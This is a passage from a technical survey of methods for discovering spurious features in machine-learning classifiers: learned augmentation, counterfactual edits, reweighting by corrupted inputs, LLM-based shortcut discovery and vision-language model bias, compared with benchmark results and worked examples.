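A single range has to be a compromise when classes need different ranges. *Rotating spiders and reflecting dogs* gives Augerino a separate set of ranges for each class. At test time the class is unknown, so the model first classifies the untransformed image and then uses the ranges for the predicted class.

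In one test, the researchers rotated most digits to any angle but kept the 6s and 9s within 45° of upright. Plain Augerino learned a single range of about ±119° for all digits, which turns many 6s into 9s. Separate ranges raised accuracy from 96.90% to 97.49%. In three other tests, plain Augerino was more accurate. On ten kinds of photographs, including crabs, clocks and houses, it scored 77.6%, compared with 72.5% for separate ranges. The separate ranges were still informative. The range for clocks was unexpectedly small, and the researchers looked at the pictures and found that many were of clock towers.

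Hounie and colleagues adapt the augmentation to each image. They minimize the ordinary loss under the constraint that the average loss on transformed images stays below a limit. For each image, the algorithm favours the transformations that produce the highest loss in the current model. If a rotation produces a loss of 2 and a shift a loss of 0.5, it aims to pick the rotation four times as often. The weight on the transformed images grows while the model violates the constraint and shrinks once the model satisfies it, so augmentation can fade out when it is no longer needed.

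With a wide choice of transformations, this method scored 97.85% on CIFAR-10, against 97.46% for TrivialAugment, which needs no tuning. On CIFAR-100, the scores were 84.89% and 84.33%. The method did slightly worse than TrivialAugment on photographs of house numbers. It is also less of a discovery procedure than Augerino. A transformation can produce a high loss because the model hasn't learned to ignore it yet or because it really changes the label, and the algorithm favours it in both cases. The method therefore relies on someone having left label-changing transformations off the list.

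### Discovering unfamiliar symmetries

Augerino learns how far to turn or stretch an image, but the kinds of transformation are fixed in advance. *LieAugmenter* (Santos-Escriche, Lin and Jegelka, 2025) learns the transformations too. It represents each one by a generator, a matrix that describes a tiny step, such as a rotation by a fraction of a degree. Repeating the step produces larger transformations. The method trains the network and the generators together on the original and transformed inputs. It also penalizes transformed inputs that are too similar to the originals, because otherwise the easiest symmetry to learn would be one that leaves the input unchanged.

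The researchers tested the method on handwritten digits rotated to all angles, then in a harder setting where the training digits were rotated by up to 90° and the test digits by more. The table also includes a variant of Augerino that learns its own generators, and LieGAN, which searches for transformations that leave the overall distribution of inputs unchanged.

| Test accuracy (%) | Same angles in training and test | New angles at test |
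|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 96.2 | 55.2 |
| Augerino variant | 96.9 | 57.7 |
| LieGAN | 98.7 | 91.6 |
| LieAugmenter | 99.1 | 90.8 |
| Rotations supplied by a person | 99.1 | 99.1 |

Santos-Escriche and colleagues describe LieAugmenter as matching the supplied rotations at new angles, but its average is eight points lower, and its results varied by more than six points between runs. Its performance is still remarkable given that it never saw an upside-down digit. It could do this well because a generator builds large rotations from small ones, so if the small ones make no difference, a large one shouldn't either. This assumption fails for a 6, which becomes a 9 when turned upside down.

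The same construction cannot produce mirror images, because no series of small rotations, shifts or stretches turns a left hand into a right one. On artificial data with no symmetry, LieAugmenter still returned a generator, but a different one in each run. Comparing the results of repeated training runs can therefore show that the data has no symmetry to find.

*Spectral Discovery of Continuous Symmetries via Generalized Fourier Transforms* (Karjol, Shubham and AP, 2026) looks for symmetries in the frequencies of a function instead of trying out transformations. If a function of two angles keeps its value whenever both turn by the same amount, it depends only on the difference between them. When we break the function into waves, as in Fourier analysis, only waves that depend on this difference alone can remain. More generally, if the angles turn at rates *a*₁ and *a*₂, only waves whose frequencies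 *m*₁ and *m*₂ satisfy *m*₁*a*₁ + *m*₂*a*₂ = 0 can remain. The method learns the rates together with the predictor and penalizes waves that break this rule.

On a simulated double pendulum, the method learned a generator almost identical to the true one. Their similarity was 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.923 for Augerino. In a particle-physics task, identifying the traces of top quarks, the method was 84.9% accurate and Augerino was 74.9% accurate. However, the method can find only one family of rotations at a time.

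None of these experiments guarantees that a search will succeed in reasonable time. In *Efficient Learning and Symmetry Discovery under Exact Invariances*, Soleymani, Tahmasebi and colleagues (September 2026) proved such a guarantee for a restricted problem, in which a person supplies a finite group of candidate transformations and the true symmetries are an unknown subgroup. The algorithm repeatedly draws a candidate at random and fits two models, one of which must be invariant to that candidate. It keeps the candidate if the invariant model does about as well as the other on held-out data. After enough draws, the kept candidates generate all the true symmetries with high probability.

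The running time is polynomial in the amount of data, the number of dimensions and the logarithm of the size of the group. It also grows as the true symmetries become a smaller share of the candidates, which limits where the method is practical. Suppose each input is a list of 20 measurements, and the candidates are the roughly 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ways of reordering it. If 19 of the measurements are interchangeable, one reordering in 20 is a true symmetry, and random draws soon find enough of them. If only ten are interchangeable, the share drops to about one in 670 billion.

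The proof also assumes that the function to be learned is typical of those with the true symmetries, because a function that almost has another symmetry could make the test give the wrong result. It covers regression with a fixed set of features, not deep networks, and it does not extend to infinite groups such as rotations by any angle.

Most of these methods start from scratch with each dataset. *Learning Operators for Symmetry Discovery* (Karjol, Laxmi and AP, 2026) trains a model on thousands of artificial functions so that it can apply what it has learned to new ones. This helps most when data are scarce and noisy. With 32 noisy measurements of a simulated magnetic energy, a version with learned corrections identified the right number of symmetries 95% of the time, compared with 20% for direct calculation. Direct calculation was always right when given 1,024 clean measurements. All the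 tests so far use synthetic data.

### Why recolouring fails on Coloured MNIST

All these methods look for transformations that do little or no harm to a model's predictions. But in Coloured MNIST, the transformation we want the model to ignore does a lot of harm. The figures below are derived from the correlations in the dataset, not measured in an experiment.

Suppose we add recolouring to the list of transformations, so that the algorithm swaps red and green with probability *s*, and training chooses *s* between 0 and 50%. At 50%, colour carries no information, which is the invariance we want. Without recolouring, the colour-only predictor has a loss of 0.423 nats, and a predictor that combines colour and shape reaches 0.354. With full recolouring, only shape is informative, and no predictor can do better than the shape-only predictor's 0.562 nats. Any amount of recolouring raises the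 lowest achievable loss.

| Probability of swapping the colour | Colour agrees with label | Lowest achievable training loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 85% | 0.354 |
| 10% | 78% | 0.436 |
| 25% | 67.5% | 0.515 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.562 |

In the Mario and Iggy example, the loss had a flat region where a small bonus could widen the range. The loss here has no such region, so Augerino with its usual small λ would keep *s* low and the model would go on using colour. A much larger λ could force full recolouring, which raises the loss by 0.208 nats, but it could also force transformations that we don't want. If an upside-down 6 looked exactly like a 9, full rotation would raise the loss of a classifier of all ten digits by only about 0.139 nats (0.2 × ln 2), because it would have to guess between 6 and 9 on a fifth of its images. If both transformations received the same bonus, any λ large enough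 to force full recolouring would therefore force full rotation too.

The other remedies do no better. Held-out images from the same environments have the same link between colour and label, so a search like AutoAugment's and the held-out test of Soleymani and colleagues would both also find that recolouring hurts performance. The marginal likelihood would reject recolouring too, because it worsens the fit by about 10,400 nats over the 50,000 training images. This penalty grows in proportion to the number of images, while the term that rewards simplicity grows only with the logarithm of that number, so more data would strengthen the rejection.

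A person who knows that colour is irrelevant can recolour every image at random and ignore the rise in training loss. The result should be close to the 73% that the network trained on grey images achieved. Augmentation works well in that case, but the person, rather than the model, has discovered which feature to ignore.

People also decide which transformations the algorithm can search. Augerino and LILA choose among shifts, rotations and stretches that someone has written down as formulas. Even LieAugmenter, which learns its own generators, searches only among transformations that a matrix can describe. No such matrix can replace the lake behind a gull with a forest without changing the gull. That requires editing the content of the picture, which a generative model may be able to do.

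## Can generated counterfactuals show which features should not matter?

Counterfactual generation, the last of the four approaches, uses two kinds of edit. One changes the label and the other changes the rest of the input, and each leaves everything else the same.

Both kinds are easy to show in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis), contradicts it or leaves it open. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, use a premise about a lady whose two children are eating pizza. It implies the hypothesis "The two children near the lady are eating something." Changing "eating" to "drinking" in the hypothesis makes the pair a contradiction, which teaches a classifier that the verb matters. Changing "lady" to "woman" in both sentences doesn't change the label,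 which teaches the classifier to ignore that word choice.

In a photograph of a gull over the sea, the first kind of edit replaces the gull with more sea, so the label "waterbird" no longer applies. The second keeps the gull and puts a forest behind it.

Someone can edit an example to change its label knowing only what the label depends on, whereas an edit that keeps the label requires knowing a nuisance feature to change. When an edit changes the label, everything left unchanged, including nuisance features nobody has thought of, appears once with each label and so doesn't help predict the label within the edited pairs.

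### Human edits and annotated regions

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, had people revise either the premise or the hypothesis so that the label changed. A network that sees only the hypothesis should do little better than guess among the three labels, but on the standard dataset, SNLI, it was right 69% of the time because the hypotheses contain clues to their labels. After retraining on data that included the human edits, it was right only 44% of the time.

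A model given both sentences and trained on 8,300 examples, most of them edited, scored 67.1% on edited test sentences. Training on 500,000 unedited examples gave 64.3%. On unedited test sentences, training on the larger dataset gave 90.4%, compared with 73.5% for the smaller one. The edited test sentences came from the same kind of human revision as the edited training sentences, which favours the smaller dataset.

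For photographs, people can mark the region that contains the object and let a program do the editing. Chang, Adam and Goldenberg (2021), in *Towards Robust Classification Model by Counterfactual and Invariant Data Generation*, made two edited copies of each training image. In one copy, a generative network painted over the object, and the training loss for that copy was −log(1 − *P*(*y*)), which penalizes the classifier for still assigning a high probability to the old label *y*. In the other copy, the program shuffled the background pixels and kept the label. The photographs came from ImageNet, a large collection of labeled images, and were grouped into nine broad classes. The test images had backgrounds from other classes.

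| Accuracy (%) | Original photographs | Background from a random other class | Background from the next class on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 82.0 | 51.5 | 47.5 |
| With the object removed | 80.5 | 53.3 | 50.0 |
| With the background shuffled | 83.5 | 57.1 | 53.3 |
| With both edits | 81.2 | 58.2 | 54.2 |

Shuffling backgrounds improved accuracy more, but removing objects reduced the classifier's reliance on backgrounds more. Replacing an image's background with one from the next class raised an ordinary classifier's probability for that class by 10.1 percentage points. The increase was 9.2 points after training with shuffled backgrounds and 7.4 points after training with objects removed. Chang and colleagues suggest that shuffling also helps because it gives the classifier more examples of the objects themselves.

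The quality of the edit matters. When the program filled the gap by repeating a patch of background, accuracy with random backgrounds fell to 46.5%, which is lower than with ordinary training. The gap also had to be a rectangle, because a bird-shaped hole would still reveal the bird.

*Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations* (Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar, 2021) introduces SPIRE, a method that uses outlines of every object in an image to search for nuisances. SPIRE covers up one type of object and counts how often the prediction for another type changes. It repeats this for every pair of types and ranks the results. When SPIRE hid the people in photographs that also showed a tennis racket, the classifier's prediction for the racket changed 63% of the time. The classifier found 86.6% of rackets in photographs with people but only 41.2% in photographs without them.

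A user then decides which of these patterns are spurious, and SPIRE adds edited images until the two objects are independent. Suppose 90 images show a racket and a person, 10 only a racket, 10 only a person and 90 neither. SPIRE adds copies of images with either the person or the racket removed until each group has 90. Removing only people would create a new shortcut, because every image with a grey box in place of a person would contain a racket.

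### Automatic edits

AutoCAD, which Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2022) introduced in a paper of the same name, automates label-changing edits for text. It has four steps:

1. Train a classifier on the original data. For each example it classifies correctly, measure how strongly its output depends on each word, using the size of the gradient, and blank out the words with the highest scores.
2. Train a second language model to fill the blanks to fit a given label, with a penalty for restoring the original words when the label is a different one.
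3. Ask this model to fill the blanks for a new label.
4. Keep the result only if the classifier from the first step also assigns it the new label.

For a premise about men riding bicycles in a line, AutoCAD changed the hypothesis "The men riding together" to "The men riding horses", which contradicts the premise. The penalty in the second step raised the share of edits that had the intended label from 42% to 69%.

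Wen and colleagues started from 20,000 SNLI examples and tested on six other datasets, several of them designed to expose shortcuts. AutoCAD's edits raised the average accuracy of BERT, a pretrained language model, from 60.4% to 68.4%, while human edits raised it to 65.4%. For the large version of BERT's successor, RoBERTa, AutoCAD's edits raised accuracy from 75.1% to 78.3%, and human edits raised it to 78.1%. These results don't show that AutoCAD's individual edits are as good as human ones, because AutoCAD could edit the whole training set and people had edited only part of it.

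AutoCAD uses a classifier to choose which words to replace when it changes an example's label, and that classifier may itself rely on shortcuts. If the classifier treats "not" as a sign of contradiction, AutoCAD will replace "not", and the new data may strengthen the link between "not" and contradiction. Wen and colleagues try to limit this by using only examples that the classifier gets right. However, a shortcut gives the right answer on most of the training data, so this filter removes few of the examples where the classifier used one. The words AutoCAD selected overlapped only moderately with those that people had marked as decisive (an F1 score of 0.46, where 1 is perfect agreement). The gains on the challenge datasets suggest that the selection is still right often enough to help.

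Edits do not have to be minimal. For sentiment classification, *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) used a language model to rewrite more of each text than the new label required. In some settings, these edits worked better than human ones.

*Counterfactual Generative Networks* (2021) describes an image generator that treats shape, texture and background as separate components, so it can combine the shape of one ImageNet class with the texture or background of another. A person chooses which component determines the label, and a classifier trained on the generated images learns to ignore the others. The generator makes it easy to produce a gull in front of a forest, but a person still has to specify that the forest is irrelevant.

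*UNMASK* discusses two later tools, both from 2025, that look for the nuisance itself. SpurLens compares a model's accuracy on images where a cue happens to be present with its accuracy on images where the cue is absent, so it measures a correlation rather than the cue's effect. ShortcutProbe finds directions in a network's internal features that act as shortcuts, but these directions may not correspond to anything a person can name.

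### Edits that cover only part of the meaning

Label-changing edits can also teach a classifier to ignore features it needs. Suppose every edit in a dataset changes only the verb, such as from "eating" to "drinking". All the other words, including "two", then appear equally often with both labels, so the classifier learns that they don't matter. But changing "two children" to "three children" would also contradict the premise.

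Joshi and He analyse this with a linear model. The label is +1 or −1, and each feature is normally distributed with variance 1 around a mean that changes sign with the label. Some features are robust, with a stable relation to the label, and the others are spurious. Each set has a mean vector of length 1, so the two signals are equally strong. People edit some of the robust features, and these account for a share *a* of the squared length of the robust mean vector.

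The ideal predictor uses all the robust features and no spurious ones. At test time, the spurious features are pure noise. The average squared difference between a model's output and the ideal output is then:

- 1/6 for a model trained without edits, which gives weight to robust and spurious features alike.
- (1 − *a*) / (2(1 + *a*)) for a model trained with edits, which uses only the edited features.

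If people edit all the robust features, *a* is 1 and the error disappears. If they edit a quarter of the robust signal, the error is 0.30, almost twice that of the model trained without edits. The edits help only if *a* is above one half. Joshi and He put this threshold at about 0.767, but their proof, unlike the formula above, omits the correlation between edited and unedited robust features, which exists because both depend on the label.

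Their experiments show the same effect in real text. They sorted human edits of SNLI into types, such as inserting a phrase, replacing a word or adding a negation, and trained RoBERTa on 700 examples and their 700 edited versions. When the edits were all insertions, the model classified 79.3% of new insertions correctly, compared with 74.9% after training on the same number of unedited examples. On negations, its accuracy was only 55.0%, compared with 69.3%. With the size of the training set fixed, including more types of edit improved accuracy on a different dataset. The harm mostly disappeared when edits made up only a tenth of a training set of 7,000, since the model still learned about the other features from the unedited examples.

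Human editors can also strengthen a shortcut. Adding a negation is an easy way to create a contradiction, and in the human-edited data, hypotheses with negation words were contradictions even more often than before the edits. Accuracy on test examples with a negation word but no contradiction fell from 63.3% to 55.7%.

### Destroying what matters

Puli, Joshi and colleagues (2022), in *Nuisances via Negativa*, destroy the meaningful features and train a model on what is left, so they don't have to edit those features precisely. If this model still predicts the label better than chance, it must be using nuisance features.

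For Waterbirds, one approach is to cut each photograph into small squares and shuffle them. This destroys the shape of a wing or a webbed foot but preserves the colour and texture of a lake. A model trained on the shuffled photographs then replaces the ordinarily trained reference model, which may not be biased enough.

One way to use the reference model is to give each training example the weight

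*p*(*y*) / *p*(*y* | *T*(*x*)),

where *T*(*x*) is the corrupted input. Suppose half the birds are waterbirds, and 90% of each kind appear on their usual background. The reference model sees the texture of water and predicts "waterbird" with 90% confidence. A waterbird on water gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or 0.56, and a waterbird on land gets 0.5/0.1, or 5. Out of 100 waterbirds, the 90 on water and the 10 on land now each have a total weight of 50, so the background no longer predicts the label.

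This works exactly only if the corrupted input contains no information about the meaningful features beyond what the nuisance already gives, and preserves everything in the nuisance that helps predict the label. Nobody can check these conditions without labels for the nuisance.

On a version of Waterbirds with the usual backgrounds reversed at test time, ordinary training scored 68.0%. Weighting with shuffled photographs scored 86.9%, almost matching the 87.2% for the same method with background labels. In chest X-rays, the task was to detect an enlarged heart, and the nuisance was which of two hospital datasets an image came from. Puli and colleagues blanked out the centre of each image, where the heart is. Accuracy was 78.7%, compared with 65.3% for ordinary training and 81.7% when the method was given the source of each image. For text, they shuffled the word order, which removes the difference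 between "Jon speaks but Bob does not" and "Bob speaks but Jon does not". Using this corruption in Just Train Twice raised worst-group accuracy on natural language inference from 71.3% to 74.3%.

The method fails if the corruption leaves meaningful features intact. For example, a tomato's colour survives shuffling, so training with the weights would make a ripeness classifier ignore colour. The method also fails if the corruption destroys the nuisance feature. For example, dogs may often appear beside cows, but shuffling removes the dog's shape as well as the cow's. The reference model then cannot learn to use the dog, so the weights do not discourage the final model from using it.

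Like Lin and colleagues, Puli and colleagues prove that labeled data alone are not enough. Their method relies on a person knowing roughly what the meaningful features look like, which is often easier than knowing the nuisances. It still uses some knowledge of the nuisance, because they chose the size of the squares and other settings with validation data that reflected it. However, the size of the squares had little effect on the Waterbirds results.

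### A full discovery pipeline for text

*UNMASK*, by Ravuru and Srivastava, uses a language model to propose nuisance features and then tests whether a classifier uses them. GPT-4o receives a definition of the task and 5,000 training examples, in small batches and without labels. It looks for surface patterns that recur in the examples but are not essential to the task, and writes each one as a line of Python that is true or false for any text. For example, one line checks whether the hypothesis is more than 1.5 times as long as the premise.

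A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks that the code matches the description. On MultiNLI, a natural language inference dataset, GPT-4o proposed 625 patterns, and 172 remained after faulty code and duplicates were removed. The program ran each pattern on all 5,000 examples and tested whether it was associated with a label, correcting for the large number of tests. Each pattern had to pass this test on one part of the data, containing 70% of the examples, and again on the remaining 30%. The ten highest-scoring patterns went on to the next stage.

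A pattern can be associated with a label in the data even if the classifier does not use it. For each pattern, GPT-4o therefore rewrote examples to remove it while keeping the label, as in the second kind of edit. For example, it changed "no one knows this construction style", in a hypothesis about temples in Nepal, to say that the style "is unknown". The code that detects the pattern then confirmed that it was gone, and Qwen3-32B labeled the new text without seeing the intended answer. In a human check of 100 accepted edits, 94 had kept their label. A pattern counted as a shortcut if removing it lowered the classifier's probability for the associated label by more than three percentage points on average and the drop was statistically significant.

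The table shows five of the ten patterns. The odds ratio is the odds of the label when the pattern is present, divided by the odds when it is absent.

| Pattern | Associated label | Odds ratio | Drop in probability (points) | Confirmed for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences share more than two words | Implied | 3.5 | 15.0 | BERT, RoBERTa |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | Left open | 3.3 | 11.1 | BERT, RoBERTa |
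| Negation word in hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.9 | 7.9 | BERT, RoBERTa |
| "There" or "is" in premise, "no" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.4 | 6.8 | BERT |
| "Always" in premise, "never" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.0 | 7.4 | Neither |

Researchers already knew about the first and third patterns, so the pipeline can recover real shortcuts. It confirmed nine of the ten patterns for BERT and six for RoBERTa. Ravuru and Srivastava take the last row as evidence that a strong association does not necessarily affect a classifier. But that test may have been too small. It had only 27 usable examples, and the measured drop was larger than for the pattern above it, which passed for BERT.

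The confirmed patterns also provide group labels. CivilComments, the set of online comments, has human labels for eight demographic groups, and the pipeline found patterns for all but "male" and "female". Retraining the last layer of BERT on groups defined by these patterns raised worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8%, about the same as the published 70.1% with human labels. The benefit depended on the training method. With another method, which trains the classifier alongside a deliberately biased model, features from simple word counts gave 69.3%, compared with 66.0% for those from *UNMASK*.

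The pipeline is consistent with the proofs that labeled data alone cannot identify a nuisance, because GPT-4o adds outside knowledge of what the task means. That knowledge can be wrong. On CivilComments, the pattern with the largest measured effect was insults such as "idiot" and "stupid". Removing the insults, along with any other listed patterns in the same comment, lowered the probability of "toxic" by about 67 points. Insults are surely part of what makes a comment toxic, so a classifier should not ignore them. The causal test can show that a classifier relies on certain words, but a person still has to judge whether it should.

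The test did better on film reviews, where the pipeline proposed words such as "superb" and "terrible". These words are strongly associated with the label because they express the reviewer's opinion. When GPT-4o removed them but kept the opinion, BERT's predictions barely changed, and the test confirmed none of the 13 patterns it could check.

One full run on MultiNLI cost less than ten dollars in language-model fees. With an open-weight model in place of GPT-4o, the discovery stages cost about three dollars and produced nine of the original ten patterns.

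### Length and formatting in preference data

Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the discovery and statistical stages on RewardBench2, a benchmark of chosen and rejected answers for testing reward models, which score language models' answers. They did not specify which biases the pipeline should look for.

In the Focus subset, answers of more than 300 words had 6.4 times the odds of being rejected, and answers with more than three bullet points had 6.1 times the odds. Chosen answers were associated with section headings in the factuality subset, with the phrase "let me help you solve this step by step" in the mathematics subset (odds ratio 22.7), and with apologetic language in the safety subset (odds ratio 25.5). The association with apologies may not be spurious, since an apology often accompanies a refusal, and refusing is sometimes the right response to a dangerous request.

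These figures describe the benchmark, not the behaviour of any reward model, because this run did not include the causal test. Some associations are also accidents of the sample, such as the one between the names of Harry Potter houses and chosen answers in one subset.

In the subset on following precise instructions, none of 95 candidate patterns passed the statistical tests. Either that subset has no such biases, or it has some that a short line of code can't express. The pipeline can count words and bullet points, but it would miss a bias towards a confident tone.

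## How do the four approaches compare, and how far do they scale?

The four approaches differ mainly in what people have to supply, and this largely determines which nuisance features each can find and how it fails.

| | Invariant risk minimization | Environment inference | Learned augmentation | Counterfactual generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What people supply | A record of which environment each example came from | A judgement that the reference model relies on the nuisance, and often group labels for tuning (XRM does without them) | A family of transformations to search | A description of the task or its meaningful features, and checks on the edits |
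| What the method finds | Features with a stable relation to the label | Examples in which the nuisance disagrees with the label | Which transformations to apply, and over what range | Features that affect the model's output but not the true label |
| Kind of invariance | Those the training data contradict | Those the training data contradict | Symmetries already in the data | Mainly those the training data contradict |
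| Main assumption | Only the nuisance's link to the label changes between environments | The nuisance is easier to learn than the useful feature | A harmless transformation does not raise the training loss | An edit changes one aspect and leaves the rest alone |
| Cost | One training run with a penalty, plus tuning | Usually two training runs | From one slightly longer run to a very large search | A generative model and several edits per example |
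| Typical failure | Keeps the nuisance if environments are too few or too similar | Discards the useful feature if that is the easier one | Keeps any nuisance that helps predict the label | Teaches the model to ignore useful features if the edits are wrong or one-sided |

### A chest X-ray classifier that reads the hospital's marker

Suppose a pneumonia classifier relies on the marker that each hospital puts on its X-rays. Hospitals A and B contribute equal numbers of images over two years. In the first year, 80% of the X-rays from A and 20% of those from B show pneumonia. Then A stops taking most of the emergency cases, and the shares become 60% and 40%. Over both years together, a guess from the marker alone is right 70% of the time. (The numbers are invented.)

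Invariant risk minimization fails here with the obvious choice of environments, one per hospital, because each marker then occurs in only one environment. A classifier that gives every X-ray from A a 70% chance of pneumonia and every X-ray from B a 30% chance is well calibrated in both environments, so its penalty is zero. The method may even penalize using the lungs, because the same faint shadow is more likely to be pneumonia at the hospital with more pneumonia patients.

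Using the two years as environments works better. The marker's reliability drops from 80% to 60% between the two years, so the marker-only classifier has IRMv1 gradients of −0.085 and +0.085. In both years, half of all X-rays show pneumonia, so the relation between lungs and diagnosis can stay the same. Whoever chooses the environments doesn't have to know about the marker, but does have to pick years over hospitals.

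Environment inference needs only the pooled images and their labels. If the reference model relies on the marker, its mistakes are the healthy patients from A and the pneumonia patients from B, and giving these images extra weight makes the marker useless for predicting pneumonia. But if the reference model has already learned to recognize obvious pneumonia, its mistakes will mostly be faint or early cases, and the marker will still influence predictions. A radiologist could tell which has happened by looking through the misclassified images.

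Learned augmentation would discover that small tilts and shifts of the X-ray don't matter, but not that the marker should be ignored. Even if someone added "blank out the corner" to the list of transformations, the algorithm would avoid it, just as it would avoid recolouring in Coloured MNIST.

One form of counterfactual generation edits an X-ray until the classifier changes its answer. If the edit alters the marker but not the lungs, a radiologist can see that the diagnosis should have stayed the same. Of the four approaches, only this one would directly show the marker to someone who wasn't looking for it. However, it requires realistic edits and someone qualified to judge them.

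### A reproducibility study with very little data

In April 2026, Delzer and Bender tested that form of counterfactual generation against four other ways of repairing a biased classifier, using nine small datasets. Two came from Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images for detecting breast cancer, where the nuisance is the image's tint, which differs between two hospitals. The others showed artificial squares, celebrity portraits or ovarian follicles. All but the follicle dataset had 800 training images and 200 validation images, and their rarest groups had eight training images and two validation images. For each dataset, they trained a small network, ResNet-18, in the ordinary way and then applied every method to it.

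Deep Feature Reweighting retrains the last layer on equal numbers of images from each group. P-ClArC estimates the direction in the network's internal features that corresponds to the nuisance and removes it, while RR-ClArC penalizes the network for responding to that direction. These three methods and group DRO all need group labels.

In Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD), a diffusion model makes four edited versions of each image, each of which changes the classifier's answer, and a teacher judges whether the class has really changed. If it hasn't, the edit must have altered something irrelevant, so CFKD adds the edited image to the training data with its original label.

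The table averages the results over the nine datasets, using correct group labels where a method needs them.

| Method | Needs group labels | Mean accuracy across groups (%) | Worst-group accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | No | 64.7 | 22.3 |
| Deep Feature Reweighting | Yes | 68.8 | 35.8 |
| Group DRO | Yes | 71.3 | 48.4 |
| P-ClArC | Yes | 75.2 | 47.9 |
| RR-ClArC | Yes | 78.9 | 60.5 |
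| CFKD | No, but needs a teacher | 84.1 | 63.4 |

CFKD had the highest mean accuracy across groups on six of the nine datasets. But its teacher, which stood in for a human expert, was a network trained on an unbiased version of the data, so CFKD had information the other methods lacked. Bender is also the lead author of the paper that introduced CFKD.

CFKD didn't help on one of the two Camelyon17 datasets, the closest case to the X-ray example. Mean accuracy stayed at 75.4%, and worst-group accuracy fell from 42.1% to 36.2%. Delzer and Bender could not work out why, because only a specialist can judge whether an edited piece of tissue still looks cancerous.

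Deep Feature Reweighting was at a disadvantage on most datasets because it had only 32 images to retrain on. The network usually classified all of them correctly already, so there was little to learn from them. But with 372 images of follicles, it raised mean accuracy from 72.5% to 82.7%, close to CFKD's 83.9%.

Delzer and Bender also tried to obtain the group labels automatically using SpRAy, which makes a heatmap of the pixels that influenced each prediction and clusters similar heatmaps. It produced usable labels for five of the nine datasets, and even for those a person usually had to draw the cluster boundaries by eye. With these labels, RR-ClArC scored 68.8% on the follicles, worse than no correction. SpRAy grouped the images in one Camelyon17 dataset by a black bar that covered part of some of them, and those in the blond-hair task by background colour. Both may well be real nuisances,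 but the experiment was designed to remove different ones.

Even correct group labels were of limited use for tuning. When a group has two validation images, its measured accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. On one of the blond-hair datasets, applying P-ClArC at the first layer of the network gave the highest validation accuracy, but applying it at the sixth gave the highest test accuracy.

### More data, more nuisances and more classes

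A larger dataset eases the shortage of rare examples, and environment inference has already worked on hundreds of thousands of online comments. Counterfactual methods that rely on a human teacher are harder to scale, because at four edits per image, a million images would require four million judgements. No amount of pooled data is enough to identify which feature is stable.

Several nuisances at once are harder to handle than one. Suppose each nuisance independently agrees with the label 95% of the time. With one nuisance, 5% of the examples conflict with it, or about 240 images in a dataset the size of Waterbirds. With two, only 0.25% conflict with both, or about 12 images, and with three, 0.0125% conflict with all of them, or fewer than one image. Invariant risk minimization also needs more environments as the number of nuisances grows. Delzer and Bender tested only one nuisance at a time.

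UrbanCars is a standard test in which a classifier must tell city cars from country cars. It has two nuisances, the background and a second object such as a traffic light or a cow, and both usually match the type of car. *Inference Dynamics*, a study from November 2026, corrects an image classifier's use of such cues while the classifier processes a picture. When it corrected one cue, the remaining influence of the other rose by more than 0.05 on the study's scale in 11.8% of cases. The increase was usually small, and correcting the cues one after the other, at different depths in the network, reduced it.

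There is less evidence on how the approaches scale with the number of classes, because most benchmarks have only two or three, including all six that Park and colleagues used in 2025. CFKD would take much more work with many classes, because an image can be changed into only one other class in a two-class task but into 99 others in a task with 100. P-ClArC removes the same direction for every class, but a feature that is a nuisance for one class may be essential for another. In DomainBed, IRM fell furthest behind ordinary training on DomainNet, which has hundreds of classes. XRM also fell furthest behind human environments on DomainNet. The number of classes may be the reason, but DomainNet differs from the other datasets in too many ways to be sure.

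### Does pretraining remove the problem?

A large pretrained model may not need training on the biased dataset. Vision-language models such as CLIP learn from pairs of images and captions collected from the web. To classify a picture, they compare it with short descriptions, such as "a photo of a sedan car", and choose the best match. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested 194 of these models without further training. The table shows how closely the models' ranking by size, or by amount of training data, matches their ranking by accuracy, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

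| Rank correlation with | ImageNet accuracy | Worst group, celebrity portraits | Worst group, UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Amount of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

Larger models are better at recognizing objects in general, but hardly any better when two nuisances point to the wrong answer. In comparisons where only model size changed, the larger model's worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars was 4.2 points lower on average. However, accuracy rose in 12 of these comparisons and fell in 13, and in one series it went from 82.4% to 34.4% to 50.4% as the models grew. With a different set of descriptions, accuracy's overall correlation with size rose from 0.05 to 0.19. It seems safer to conclude that size doesn't reliably help than that it hurts.

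Sarridis and colleagues have more confidence in carefully filtered training data. Models trained on one filtered collection of about two billion pairs averaged 78.7% on the worst group in UrbanCars, compared with 54.1% for models trained on an unfiltered collection of similar size. But models trained on another curated collection of similar size averaged only 49.7%, and at about a billion pairs, models trained on one filtered and one unfiltered collection both averaged 62.0%. The models trained on these collections also differed in architecture.

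One of the best of the 194 models, a version of SigLIP, reached 89.2% on the worst group of the celebrity portraits, about the same as group DRO with groups from XRM (89.1%), and 86.4% on UrbanCars. On these benchmarks, a good pretrained model can replace nuisance discovery, but it is hard to know which model is good. Another model had almost the same ImageNet accuracy as this one (83.0% against 83.1%) but scored 31.2% on UrbanCars. Someone choosing between them without group labels could not have predicted this gap from their ImageNet accuracy.

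Models that combine vision with a full language model also rely on nuisances. SpurLens, by Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025), uses GPT-4 to propose up to 32 objects or background elements that often appear with a given object. A separate detector ranks real photographs by how clearly each cue is present, and SpurLens compares the model's answers on the highest- and lowest-ranked photographs. Llama-3.2 recognized fire hydrants 96% of the time in street scenes but 83% of the time in unusual places such as a warehouse. On the COCO photographs, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 88.0% with the most influential cue for each object to 67.6% without it. Telling a model in the prompt which cues were spurious made little difference.

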